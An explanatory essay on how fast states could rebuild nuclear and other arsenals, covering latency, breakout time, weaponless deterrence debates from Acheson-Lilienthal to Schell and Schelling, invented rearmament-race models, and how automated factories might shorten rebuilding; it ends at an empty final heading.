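# Rearmament speed and arms control when automated factories can rebuild arsenals

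## Latency, breakout time and automated industry

Rearmament speed is the time a state needs to turn factories, laboratories and stocks of material back into weapons that it gave up or agreed to limit. Arms control treaties mostly limit finished items, such as warheads and launchers, rather than the ability to make more of them, so the value of a limit depends partly on how long a state would need to undo it. For nuclear weapons, estimates are usually months or years. Automated industry, in which software and robots do most of the design, setup and machine work, might reduce the time to weeks for some weapons. States might then be able to manage with fewer weapons, or they might find that faster rearmament makes the world more dangerous.

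Latent capacity is the ability to produce a weapon, held in reserve. Nuclear latency is the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons without possessing any. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment use "latency" more narrowly, for capabilities that accumulate unintentionally, for example as a by-product of civil nuclear power. They use "hedging" when a government builds up the option on purpose. The wider sense is more useful for arms limits, because a rival has to plan for the capacity whatever the motive behind it. A threshold state has no nuclear weapons but could build one soon after deciding to. Levite and Dalton put "soon" at roughly three to six months for a first device.

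Reconstitution means rebuilding weapons or forces that a state gave up. It should be faster than building them the first time because the technical problems have already been solved, though expertise can be lost as the people who solved them retire. To keep reconstitution quick, a state can hold a virtual arsenal, meaning the parts, material and production capacity to assemble weapons within a known time, but that time is hard to measure.

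### The capability schedule

In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling returned to a question he had asked in 1976, whether India had the bomb. India had exploded a nuclear device a couple of years earlier and claimed to be interested only in peaceful explosions. Schelling thought that people who asked the question wanted to know whether India could produce a weapon if it chose, and did not much care whether it had a finished one in storage. Switzerland, he suggested, did not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A proper answer would therefore be a schedule of how many weapons, of what yield, a government could mobilize by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. India, which has since made weapons, might need "a few weeks, or less", depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

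Such a schedule is easy to draw. Put the days since the decision along the bottom and the number of usable weapons up the side. In the simplest case three numbers fix the curve. It stays at zero for a delay *D*, while the state designs, retools and gathers what it needs. It then climbs at a rate *r*, the number of weapons the plants finish each day, until it hits a ceiling *C*, where some material runs out. From day *D* onward the number of weapons on day *t* is

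$$N(t) = \min\big(C,\; 1 + r\,(t - D)\big),$$

counting whole weapons only. For nuclear weapons the ceiling comes from fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every such weapon needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses a yardstick of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for one first-generation weapon. A state with 80 kilograms of plutonium and no way of making more has a ceiling of about ten.

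In an invented example, State A has those 80 kilograms and a small team that stays in practice. Its delay is 20 days, and it then finishes one weapon every ten days, up to a limit of ten. State B has kept nothing ready but has much larger industry and more material. Its delay is 60 days, and it then finishes one weapon a day, up to a limit of 100.

| Days after the decision | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
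| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 60 | 5 | 1 |
| 65 | 5 | 6 |
| 90 | 8 | 31 |
| 110 | 10 | 51 |
| 160 | 10 | 100 |

State A can build its first weapon forty days sooner than state B, so most people would call A closer to the bomb. But B reaches ten weapons in 69 days, while A needs 110. B also has fifty weapons by day 109, a total A never reaches.

Breakout time is the time from a decision to break a limit until a *stated* military capability exists. In the simple model, the time to the *k*-th weapon is *D* + (*k* − 1)/*r*, provided *k* is no larger than *C*. In nuclear debates the stated capability is usually enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. A state reaches that point partway through the delay, before it has built a weapon, and two states with the same breakout time in this sense can have very different curves afterward.

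### Breakout time against response time

A short breakout time is alarming only if rivals need longer than that to detect the work, decide how to respond and act. Suppose A's rivals need five days to detect it, ten to decide and fifteen to strike or start their own production. By the end of those thirty days, A has two weapons. The same response to B would finish with a month to spare.

If B works covertly, it will probably go slower, and its first weapon might arrive on day 90. But if rivals spot the work only on day 75, they have fifteen days to decide and act when they need twenty-five, so B's slower route leaves them worse off. Levite and Dalton call this route sneak-out, to distinguish it from breakout. They presume that sneak-out takes longer, but think it would be extremely difficult to estimate the difference rigorously while the work was under way.

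Levite and Dalton distrust breakout figures more generally. Analysts measure fissile material because it is the bottleneck that outsiders can most easily observe and count. A usable nuclear force also needs a working warhead design, delivery vehicles, trained units with command and control, and a policy for the whole enterprise. The IAEA checks what states declare about nuclear material, but no international body has a formal mandate to assess warhead work or delivery vehicles. Outside experts tend to judge by their own countries' practice, which may be decades old and more cautious than that of a state in a hurry. Insiders can also misjudge the pace, and Iraqi scientists seem to have promised Saddam Hussein one that was not technically feasible. Rivals of a state with an estimated breakout time of twenty days therefore cannot be sure that the estimate is right. Levite and Dalton conclude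 that the time to produce one bomb's worth of material gives at best a partial and imprecise idea of how long other states would have to respond.

How a rival acts when it has too little time depends on what it fears. A state starts a preventive war because it expects the other side to be stronger later, and it launches a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack. On day 5 of its schedule, A has no weapon to use, so a strike on its workshops would be preventive. On day 25, with one weapon built and a crisis under way, the same strike might be preemptive. A delay of several years gives inspectors and diplomats time to act between these two situations, but a delay of three weeks can put both into a single crisis. Largely for this reason, Schelling expected the urge to preempt to dominate in a disarmed world. Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side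 gains by striking first in a crisis, would then depend on how well a state could protect its factories as well as its missiles.

### What automation would change

Automated industry would affect both the delay and the rate, in different ways. Suppose B's 60-day delay consists of 20 days of design, 25 days of retooling (changing the machines, fixtures and programs over from civilian goods) and 15 days of processes whose length is set by physics or chemistry, such as the curing of an explosive charge. If software and robots did the design and retooling five times faster, the delay would fall to 24 days. Even if design and retooling took no time, the delay would still be 15 days.

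The production rate depends on labour and hours. A plant that goes from one eight-hour shift a day to running day and night triples its output, as long as parts keep arriving and the machines keep working. B would then finish its hundred weapons after 33 days of production instead of 99. With both changes, it reaches its ceiling on day 57 instead of day 159.

State A gains much less. Tripling its rate brings the tenth weapon forward from day 110 to day 50, but its plutonium then runs out. Automated workshops could eventually ease the shortage of weapons material by building more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Somebody would still have to run the centrifuges or reactors long enough to produce the material, and Levite and Dalton describe the step from pilot production to near-industrial scale as challenging, costly and risky. The slowest stage limits the pace of nuclear weapons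 production, and it is likely to be one that robots help least. Drones are different because their motors and chips are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military uses, and civilian trade already supplies them in bulk.

Automation also leaves unchanged several requirements that the curve omits, since *N*(*t*) is only a count of weapons. Crews must learn to handle the weapons, commanders need procedures that prevent theft and accidental launch, and a cabinet has to reach a decision.

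Very short times to a nuclear weapon have a precedent. By Levite and Dalton's account, India and Pakistan in the 1990s were hours or days from assembling a bomb, because they had already made the parts and kept them separate. Their speed did not depend on fast manufacture. Countries that have not yet made the parts need longer. Levite and Dalton think Japan, which has had plutonium reprocessing technology since the 1970s, could probably develop nuclear weapons within months. Schelling's "few weeks" for India was one strategist's guess, hedged with a condition about readiness.

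Evidence on production rates suggests that rearmament would take longer than weeks. In 2015 the US Congress set a target of making 80 plutonium pits, the cores of warheads' first stages, a year by 2030. Energy Department officials later judged the target unattainable, according to a Foreign Affairs article summarised in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul (*Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*). The United States had decades of experience and a very large budget, but this was a peacetime programme, so it is weak evidence of what the country could do under threat.

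The speed-ups in the example and the split of B's sixty days are invented, so they are not evidence that an arsenal can now be rebuilt from raw stocks in weeks. Automated industry does not yet exist at the scale the argument needs, and it is an open question whether plants could switch from civilian to military work that quickly and whether rivals would see the switch in time. Whatever the answers, a faster production line shortens the wait, while the stock of material still limits how large the arsenal can get.

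### The limits now in force

The arms limits that rearmament would break have already weakened. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) recounts that Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the caps informally for another year, and that Washington let the treaty lapse without a formal reply. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said on 11 February that Russia would respect the caps only as long as the United States did not exceed them. Negotiators reportedly also discussed a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but US officials did not.

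No binding limit has replaced the treaty. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and adopted a statement that promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but gives no numbers or dates (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for saying that a formal dialogue would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Коммерсантъ, *Рябков*, 2026). A week after the summit Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that the three governments had not yet planned separate consultations (Башинформ, *Ушаков*, 2026). The measures that survive are Cold War ones for reducing nuclear risk, such as the agreement to give notice of missile launches (European Council on Foreign Relations, *From declaration to feasibility*).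 They lower the chance of a misunderstanding but do not limit arsenals.

Latent capacity already matters in this dispute, even without automated factories. A day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that his country "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" that the president could draw on. Arms controllers call such a reserve a hedge, meaning warheads or production capacity that a state keeps in case threats grow or weapons fail. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US side in negotiating the treaty, warned senators that Russia could pull ahead quickly if the two countries raced to load more warheads onto their missiles. She was describing a schedule in Schelling's sense, with a short delay and a ceiling that depends on how many warheads each side has in store.

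People who take the prospect of much faster rearmament seriously can hold one of four positions. Some would rely on the capacity to rebuild instead of on weapons, a policy known as weaponless deterrence, in which the threat to rearm deters attack as missiles do now. Others distrust that capacity because they expect a crisis to set off a race that rewards whoever arms first. A middle position is to keep a small arsenal, with the factories as backup. The fourth is to limit the factories along with the weapons. The factual disputes are over how fast states could rebuild nuclear and conventional arms, and whether latent capacity has ever deterred anyone or has mainly invited attack. The disputes about treaties are over whether limits can hold when either side could undo them within weeks, and whether disarmament can be irreversible once anyone can copy the design files.

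## The case for rebuilding capacity in place of weapons

Weaponless deterrence is an idea almost as old as the bomb. Its supporters and critics agree that physicists and engineers will still know how to make bombs after governments scrap them. Critics conclude that a ban would never be safe, while supporters argue that a state that broke the ban would soon face rivals that had rearmed too, so a government able to foresee this would have little reason to rearm.

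### Balanced plants

In March 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, with sole charge of every dangerous activity in atomic energy: raw materials, the plants that make bomb material, and research on explosives. Nations and their citizens could carry on the rest, under licence and light inspection. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal wrote the report for a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson. The board had also considered an agreement simply outlawing the bomb and one backed by inspectors, but trusted neither.

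The Authority's plants would have to stand on some nation's soil, and its guards could not hold them against that nation's army. The board therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that no nation need fear that those in another would give an aggressor an advantage. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize similar ones on theirs. The board called this "the real protection". In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former US envoy on nuclear nonproliferation, quotes the passage and traces the idea of deterrence by rebuilding to it.

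Seizing an international plant would also alert other countries, because no government could disguise it as routine activity. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that this warning would give them time to prepare. It also argued that a rival with complete theoretical knowledge but no plants would need many years to produce atomic weapons, so the location of the plants mattered more than keeping the theory secret. The United States proposed a version of the scheme, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations, but it failed there, so nobody has tested whether the balance would hold.

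### Making a breach unprofitable

The American strategist Herman Kahn, who wrote about how countries might fight and survive nuclear wars, suggested in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that a mobilization base, meaning the plants, stocks and plans from which a country can expand its forces, might be most valuable under an arms control treaty. In a 1984 book that Ford quotes, Kahn argued that a country that can react quickly to a violation can safely accept treaties that would otherwise be too risky. The prospect of an accelerated arms race would also be a "very credible" penalty to Soviet leaders who were thinking of cheating. But Kahn wanted the base to stand behind a sizeable arsenal, and he thought a fully disarmed world would be hopelessly unstable unless somebody found a way to deal with hidden bombs.

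A short sum makes the penalty clearer. Suppose a violator starts on day 0 and needs *D*₁ days to finish its first weapon. Its rivals notice after *s* days, take *d* days to decide, and then need *D*₂ days to finish a weapon of their own. The violator is the only armed state for

$$W = s + d + D_2 - D_1$$

days, if the result is positive. After that it faces armed rivals and has lost whatever the treaty gave it.

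The main question is whether a violator could do anything in those *W* days that would last once the others had rearmed. Perkovich and Acton, in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009), doubt it. They expect other states to mobilise against the violator, with rebuilt nuclear weapons if necessary, so that it could not hold territory for long. They argue that nuclear weapons have deterred attacks on their owners but have not served as a shield for conquest. That record comes from a world in which other states already had the bomb, so it is only a rough guide to what a temporary monopoly would be worth.

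### Schell's *The Abolition*

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, went further than Kahn and argued that deterrence could rest entirely on the ability to rebuild weapons. His book *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) described what a nuclear war would do. The historian Martin Sherwin recalls in the Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin* that readers complained it offered no route to abolition. Schell replied with *The Abolition* (1984).

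By Ford's account, Schell thought that planners had got stuck because every scheme for abolition seemed to need a world government, which hardly anyone wanted to found. A workable ban therefore had to be one that sovereign states enforced themselves. Schell argued that this was possible because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. If one power used that knowledge to build an overwhelming arsenal, the nations it threatened would use it too, and the world would return to something like the balance of terror that existed before abolition. The violator would have run great risks for no advantage. Any government can foresee this, so the threat to rebuild would replace missiles as the deterrent. In Schell's words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation".

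If states kept only the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, a violator would have a lead of months or years. Schell therefore wanted the treaty to permit and regulate considerable preparations for making nuclear arms, with the main powers in a defined state of readiness. In Perkovich and Acton's summary, the former nuclear states would keep fissile material, trained workers and production plants, and could produce weapons within weeks. Schell also thought anti-missile defences could help, because a force built in secret would be small and untested, while the defences could be large, openly deployed and thoroughly tested.

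The scheme requires very little trust. Acton (2016) notes in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* that it appeals to the same self-help reasoning that realists use to explain why disarmament is neither feasible nor desirable. Schell relied on each nation's knowledge that a breakdown would benefit no one, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that he never explained who would preserve the stalemate, or how. A quarter of a century later, Schell wrote in *The Power of Abolition* that if Russia were the violator, neither the United States nor anyone else could do anything to stop it except return to nuclear arms.

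### How much to keep

Later writers accepted Schell's mechanism, or Kahn's, but disagreed about how much hardware should remain. Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, two defence industry consultants, wrote about weapons in general in 1990. Ford quotes their proposal for small standing forces backed by "virtual" deployments. Engineers would develop and demonstrate a system, then keep it a chosen length of time away from deployment. That time could change with circumstances. Gold and Wagner regarded the demonstrated ability to produce as a product in its own right, because it could convince an adversary that a new build-up would gain it nothing.

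In 1993 a team at the RAND Corporation, working for the US Air Force, applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons and called the result "virtual abolition". The major powers would accept intrusive inspection and keep only a small number of finished weapons, to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands. They would also keep enough production capacity to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months.

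Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on virtual arsenals, proposed that states keep no nuclear weapon in working order but keep nearly all the parts. They would store missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads, partly dismantled, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. In a 2010 paper, the physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz considered a world with no nuclear weapons at all. Ford draws on their work more for its ideas about protection than about speed. Former nuclear powers would keep their rebuilding capacity in deep tunnels, and allies without such capacity could rely on it for protection. Drell and Jeanloz added that it was not yet clear whether a world without nuclear weapons could be stable.

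Mazarr's timeline is days because a state with the arsenal he describes would only have to assemble parts, as India and Pakistan could in the 1990s. Faster factories would hardly change that schedule. Automated industry matters most to RAND's timeline of months, which assumes large-scale manufacturing, and to Schell's timeline of weeks, which also depends on production. Ford hopes rebuilding capacity can make smaller arsenals acceptable, but in the Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons* he calls a world of former nuclear powers poised to rebuild "much more problematic".

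Supporters can also point out that governments already react to weapons that do not yet exist. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, hurried to Tokyo to reassure the Japanese government about the alliance. The foreign minister, Taro Aso, then said Japan was "absolutely not considering" nuclear arms, because it had her assurance. Ford reads this as a country drawing security from weapons it might build. But the episode shows an ally offering reassurance, while the later statistical studies try to test whether enemies hold back. Latent capacity is also common whether or not anyone plans for it. Perhaps forty countries had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons by the time of Mazarr's book, so in practice states can choose only how to manage it.

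### What the argument needs

For the threat to work, rivals must be able to rebuild about as fast as the violator. If both sides need 60 days to rebuild, and the rivals take 5 days to notice the violation and 10 to decide, *W* is 15 days. If the violator needs only 20 days, *W* is 55. Mazarr recognised the danger that one state might build a handful of working weapons before its rivals could. The nuclear analyst Oleg Bukharin raised the same concern about real arsenals in *A Breakdown of Breakout*, after the United States and Russia agreed in 2002 to cut their deployed warheads without having to destroy the ones they removed. He argued that the two countries should make sure, before cutting further, that neither could gain an overwhelming advantage by rebuilding quickly.

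As Schell insisted, the capacity must also survive an attack, since a state that has lost its workshops cannot respond at any speed. Drell and Jeanloz thought that modern tunnelling made this fairly easy, but Ford objects that a state would have to protect storage sites, assembly plants, missiles, loading crews and communications as well as the components. An enemy can stop an armed missile on a submarine at sea only by destroying the submarine or the missile, but it can stop a warhead kept in pieces on land by disrupting any step needed to assemble and launch it. Ford's objection is stronger, because tunnels protect objects and the threat depends on a working organisation.

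Rivals also have to notice a breach quickly and then act on it. Fetter (1997) judged that many of the techniques for checking disarmament, such as tagging warheads, did not require a dramatic improvement in world politics. Deciding how to respond may take longer than detecting the breach. The weapons inspector David Kay, whom Ford cites, warned that leaders sometimes avoid finding violations because the consequences are so unwelcome, and gave the example of Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. Perkovich and Acton point out that even a government that inspectors catch long before it has a weapon can claim a peaceful purpose, and other states may disagree for months about whether to believe it.

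The threat to rebuild weapons in response, even quickly, deters only a state that wants a nuclear advantage. Ford observes that a country afraid of a neighbour's much larger conventional army might prefer a world in which everyone has nuclear weapons again, so the threat would not stop it. The RAND scheme therefore required states to rely on nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands.

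Faster industry would help most against hidden bombs. If a state revealed a secret stock on day 0, and its rivals took 10 days to decide and 60 to build, it would be the only one with bombs for 70 days. If automation cut the building time to 24 days, as in the hypothetical case of State B, that period would fall to 34 days. Automation would also narrow the gap in building time between states with unequal industries, provided that both gained from it. If times of 20 and 60 days fell to 8 and 24, the gap would fall from 40 days to 16.

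The gain disappears when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. *W* then remains 15 days however fast the factories are, because only the time to notice and decide is left. After 15 days, a violator that finishes one weapon a day would have 16, and one that finishes three a day would have 46. Inspectors and cabinets would therefore have to speed up along with the factories. Detection might even get harder, because a civilian plant that changes its programs overnight gives no signal like the visible seizure the 1946 board could count on. Automation might help capacity survive if ordinary factories across a country could take on the work, though the plutonium would probably still be kept in a few vaults.

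### The objection from disarmament supporters

Schelling objected as a strategist, fearing a race to rearm, which the next section discusses. People who want abolition have a different objection. Roy McFarlane, who reviewed Schell's book for a Canadian peace newspaper, regretted that the plan relied on continued deterrence (McFarlane (1984), in *The Abolition*). The German political scientist Harald Müller developed this objection most fully. In *The Importance of Framework Conditions*, he argues that virtual arsenals are a bad permanent arrangement because they keep alive the belief that nuclear war is possible at any time. Governments that believe this will need to be able to rearm very quickly in case others cheat. Each will watch for signs that a rival is slightly closer to a usable weapon, and the resulting race will erode the trust on which abolition depends. He thought the risk of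 a first strike might become greater than it ever was in the Cold War.

Müller also worried about the "arsenal-keepers" who would maintain the capacity. He expected them to behave like past nuclear establishments, asking for more money, urging their governments to hedge harder and probably favouring a return to real weapons. He added that disarmament changes the conditions in which it takes place. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1986 to admit observers to its military exercises, every expert saw that this was momentous, but none predicted that it would end in German unification. Nobody can know today what states will fear a generation into disarmament, so a permanent virtual arsenal might preserve fears that would otherwise have disappeared.

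Perkovich and Acton reply, in effect, that some readiness is unavoidable. A country that razed its weapons complex would still have its experts. Opposition parties would attack any government that gave up its last weapon with no way back, and once one nuclear state insisted on a reserve, the others would either copy it or keep their bombs. South Africa, the only country to have eliminated an arsenal it built itself, did so in secret. But readiness can be fairly passive, so that rearming would take at least several months instead of a few weeks. Schell wanted further steps "below zero" after abolition, and finally a law that would make mere possession of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity.

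This narrows the disagreement, because Müller was willing to consider virtual arsenals as a passing stage if states agreed beforehand how to build them down. His point about the people who would maintain these arsenals is harder to answer. Perkovich and Acton themselves expect weapons laboratories to lobby for extensive infrastructure, and the laboratories' staff would have to carry out the final dismantling. A more passive reserve needs fewer staff, but it also makes the response to a state with hidden bombs slower, which weakens the penalty Kahn relied on. Automated industry might ease that trade-off if civilian factories could do most of the work and only a small team had to stay in practice. But it would also make Müller's final stage much harder, because no country is likely to dismantle its ordinary industry to prove that it will never rearm.

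## The case that fast rearmament is destabilizing

Schell expected governments in a disarmed world to hold back because each would know that the others could rebuild. Schelling asked what they would do once a major war had begun or looked likely. He raised this question in a 1962 article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, and his 2009 essay, according to Ford, sums up the answer. Every country able to rebuild would keep plans ready to do so and to attack its rivals' nuclear plants first. Schelling thought this "nervous world" would be more dangerous than the present one, in which the nuclear powers have spent decades learning to protect their weapons from surprise attack.

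### The race a war would start

Schelling pointed out that major wars happened before nuclear weapons existed, so disarmament might not prevent them. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. Governments in a future war would not have to invent them. Schelling also thought a responsible government would keep fissile material available, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. Each government would have to assume that the others had done the same, so each would start rebuilding its arsenal when war broke out, for fear that the others had already started.

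The first state to finish might bomb the enemy's laboratories and plants, keep building, and demand surrender. It might instead threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy let in teams to search for its experts, material and equipment. Schelling also mentioned a strike on the enemy's leaders, and wrote that all these actions would be in the interest of self-defence. Kahn had argued in 1960 that a state with a lead might even think that attacking its opponent would do the world a service by ending the arms race before a balance of terror returned.

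In *Facing the central questions of nuclear disarmament*, Miles (2018) thinks the incentive to rearm during a major war would be much stronger than the incentive to build the bomb was in the Second World War. Germany and the United States pursued the bomb then even though few people understood what it could do or how to make it. He concludes that governments must either find a way to rule out rearmament in the middle of a major war or get rid of war first.

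Disarmament advocates have replied that the winner of such a race would gain less than Schelling supposed. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) cited Ward Wilson's argument that destroying cities has never won a war. The American Civil War ended when the Confederate armies were surrounded and faced defeat, not when Sherman burned Atlanta, and a handful of nuclear weapons is of little use against armies. Bollfrass added that before disarming, the major powers would have accepted this reasoning and arranged a swift conventional response to violations, and Russia and the United States would have had to settle their main disputes.

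His point about cities is a fair warning that one bomb does not guarantee victory. It is a weaker objection to Schelling's scenario, in which the first bombs fall on laboratories and plants and a few might be enough. The argument about better relations is weaker still. Good relations might well be a condition for signing the treaty, but Schelling was describing a war decades later, after those relations had failed.

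Schelling's own account of history partly supports Bollfrass. He counted about eight wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, including the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Both powers accepted failure without using the bomb, so a disarmed government might also lose a war without rebuilding the bomb. But neither power was fighting for survival, and neither faced an enemy that could have built a bomb first. Schelling credited the long record of non-use partly to a taboo, which might outlast the weapons, and partly to mutual deterrence, which by his argument would not.

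### Why a factory may deter less than a missile

In Mazarr's 1997 book on virtual arsenals, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz answered Schell's line about factories deterring factories. Ford quotes his reply: "Only the products of factories can serve as instruments of deterrence." An enemy gains little by attacking first if a country has missile submarines at sea, because the country can still retaliate. But if the country has only a factory, it must finish a weapon before it can retaliate, so its enemy has a strong reason to bomb the factory before then. Waltz concluded that virtual arsenals would bring back the temptation to move first, which survivable weapons had removed.

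Waltz also worried about small, quick conquests. In a scenario familiar from the Cold War, an aggressor seizes Hamburg before its opponents can mobilize. Once they have rearmed, they must decide whether retaking the city is worth a nuclear war. Staff at the American weapons laboratories told Ford that an aggressor might time such an attack to end before its victim could rebuild. Faster industry would help the defender in this case, since an enemy can do much less if rebuilding takes three weeks instead of a year.

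Critics of disarmament also worry about what strategists call the instability of small numbers, meaning that a small change matters more when arsenals are small. Ten hidden bombs add 1 per cent to an arsenal of a thousand, double an arsenal of ten, and give their owner a monopoly in a world that has otherwise disarmed. Kahn therefore wanted arsenals large enough that the discovery of a secret stock would not upset the balance. Charles Glaser's 2008 essay *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited* is one of the few works that Schelling listed as openly questioning the goal of total disarmament.

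Miles finds a similar problem in attack and defence. When an enemy has few weapons, a first strike could realistically aim to destroy most of them, and missile defences that could not stop hundreds of warheads might stop the remaining few. Disarming states could take years to pass through these low numbers, with inspectors present. States in a rearmament race would pass back through them during a crisis, and faster factories would give them less time to work out what the other side intended.

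### A race between two states

When both sides rebuild faster, the slower one is exposed for less time. In an invented example, North and South have both disarmed and start rebuilding on the same day, but South takes 20 per cent longer to finish its first weapon. If North needs a year, South needs 438 days, so North is the only one with nuclear weapons for about ten weeks. If North needs three weeks, South is exposed for about four days.

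Suppose also that in the slow race North finishes another weapon every 14 days after its first. If every stage speeds up by the same factor, North finishes one about every 19 hours in the fast race. In the lower half of the table, North starts in secret, and South needs 30 days to notice and 10 to decide.

| | North needs a year | North needs three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| North's first weapon | day 365 | day 21 |
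| **Both start on day 0** | | |
| South's first weapon | day 438 | day 25 |
| South's exposed period | 73 days | 4 days |
| North's weapons when it ends | 6 | 6 |
| **South starts 40 days late** | | |
| South's first weapon | day 478 | day 65 |
| South's exposed period | 113 days | 44 days |
| North's weapons when it ends | 9 | 55 |

If both sides start together, a government that expects a four-day lead has less reason to begin than one that expects ten weeks. In ten weeks, North could issue an ultimatum, wait for an answer and send teams to search South's laboratories. Four days is hardly enough for the search, and South could hope to hold out until it had its own weapon. But North has six weapons at the end of the gap in either race, and bombing a plant takes hours. A four-day lead is of little use for blackmail but long enough for an attack, so a leader who wanted to use it would have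 to strike almost at once.

The fast race also leaves less time to correct mistakes. South might wrongly believe that North has begun rebuilding and start rebuilding in response, and North might then do the same. If inspectors need 25 days to establish that the first alarm was false, both states in the slow race are by then about 7 per cent of the way to a bomb and can stop. In the fast race, North already has several weapons and South is about to finish its first. Diplomats would have to persuade both to disarm during the crisis that made them start rebuilding.

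A secret start does the most harm. The 40-day delay makes South's exposure about 1.5 times as long in the slow race and more than ten times as long in the fast one. North would also have its first weapon nine days before South noticed anything. Schelling noted that preparations in a crisis should be either discreet enough not to alarm the enemy or visible enough that their absence reassures it. Rebuilding would be hard to keep within either rule, because a state must hold exercises to keep its crews competent. Ford points out that inspectors would have to distinguish these exercises from actual rebuilding, and that an exercise held at a tense moment might set off the race.

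The table assumes that South's plants survive. Ford points out that an enemy need only disrupt one step. If South needs five steps, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If a step fails, South's exposure may never end, however fast its remaining factories are.

Dispersal can improve these odds a good deal. With two separate sites for each step, the chance that at least one survives is 99 per cent for each step and about 95 per cent for the whole chain. Drell and Jeanloz's tunnels would raise these chances further. North would then gain much less by striking, and its four-day lead would matter little. But, as Mazarr acknowledged, inspectors must know where the sites are, and whatever they learn could help an attacker choose targets.

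If more than two states can rebuild their arsenals, a race could start in more places. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of beginning to rebuild in a given year, independently of the others. With two states, the chance that at least one starts is about 4 per cent a year, and with ten it is about 18 per cent. Brad Roberts, a strategist whom Ford cites, calls the possible result "wildfire" proliferation, in which each country reacts to its neighbours' preparations by stepping up its own. A government might also have to prepare against several enemies at once.

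The presence of many states able to rearm could also restrain the leader. North might cripple South with its six weapons while eight other countries finished building theirs. Peter Wilson, who co-wrote RAND's work on "virtual abolition", wondered whether an American president would restart production for anything short of an extraordinary threat, knowing that many other countries would follow. That hesitation would prevent some unnecessary races, but it would also make the promise to answer a violator less believable, and weaponless deterrence depends on that promise.

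### Competing to rebuild faster

Since a lead in a race could be so valuable, states would have reason to compete in peacetime over how quickly they could rebuild, and they could do so without building a forbidden weapon. Ford calls this competition a "racing race". Engineers might design warheads in modules for quick assembly, or make components in advance and store them. In an older example, Kahn noted that the best turret for an M-60 tank was a single casting that only a few foundries could make, so a country preparing to mobilize should accept a slightly worse turret in several pieces that almost any foundry could cast.

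States would also start from unequal positions. Acton, Ifft and McLaughlin (2011), in *Arms Control and Deterrence*, expect nuclear deterrence to remain vital for some time after the last weapon is gone. In a conference paper of the same title, which Ford cites, they noted that Russia regularly remanufactures its warheads while the United States maintains old ones, so Russia can probably make many more plutonium pits a year. Mazarr feared that dictatorships might rebuild faster than democracies, whose legislatures and pressure groups could slow the decision. A treaty could in theory require equal rebuilding times, but Ford doubts this could work, because the times depend on secret designs, military procedures and research that nobody can keep constant.

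Fast rearmament can be dangerous even if no state wants to strike first. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, warned that crews who had not recently practised fitting warheads to missiles would make more errors. States that could not afford a polished rebuilding programme might also skip safety features.

Blair nevertheless thought a race would be fairly stable, because the first rebuilt forces would provide "ballast" by being ready for use while the rest followed. Ford replied that if ready weapons steady a crisis, this is an argument for keeping some. Mazarr offered a different reassurance, that states were very unlikely to plan to launch weapons as soon as they had assembled them. But a government that was losing a war and had a monopoly for a few days might launch even without such a plan.

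Defenders of disarmament also argue that even a dangerous rearmament race might be better than today's arsenals. A reader commenting on Miles's article argued that a country that rebuilt and used one bomb would do terrible damage, but far less than a full exchange between Russia and the United States. If disarmament made nuclear use ten times as likely but each use killed a hundredth as many people, the expected toll would fall by nine-tenths. The assumption that each use would kill so few people is weak, because states in a race would keep building after the first bomb. Foreign Policy In Focus accepts that virtual deterrence could make nuclear war more likely, but regards the stability of the existing balance as an illusion, since some nuclear states still see their weapons as useful for striking first.

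In a summary of his study *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?*, Ford (2010) describes the suggestion that the problem of rearmament races might be "self-solving", because states friendly enough to abolish their weapons would have little reason to race. He notes that other supporters of weaponless deterrence think its whole attraction is that it does not require such friendship.

### What automation does to the argument

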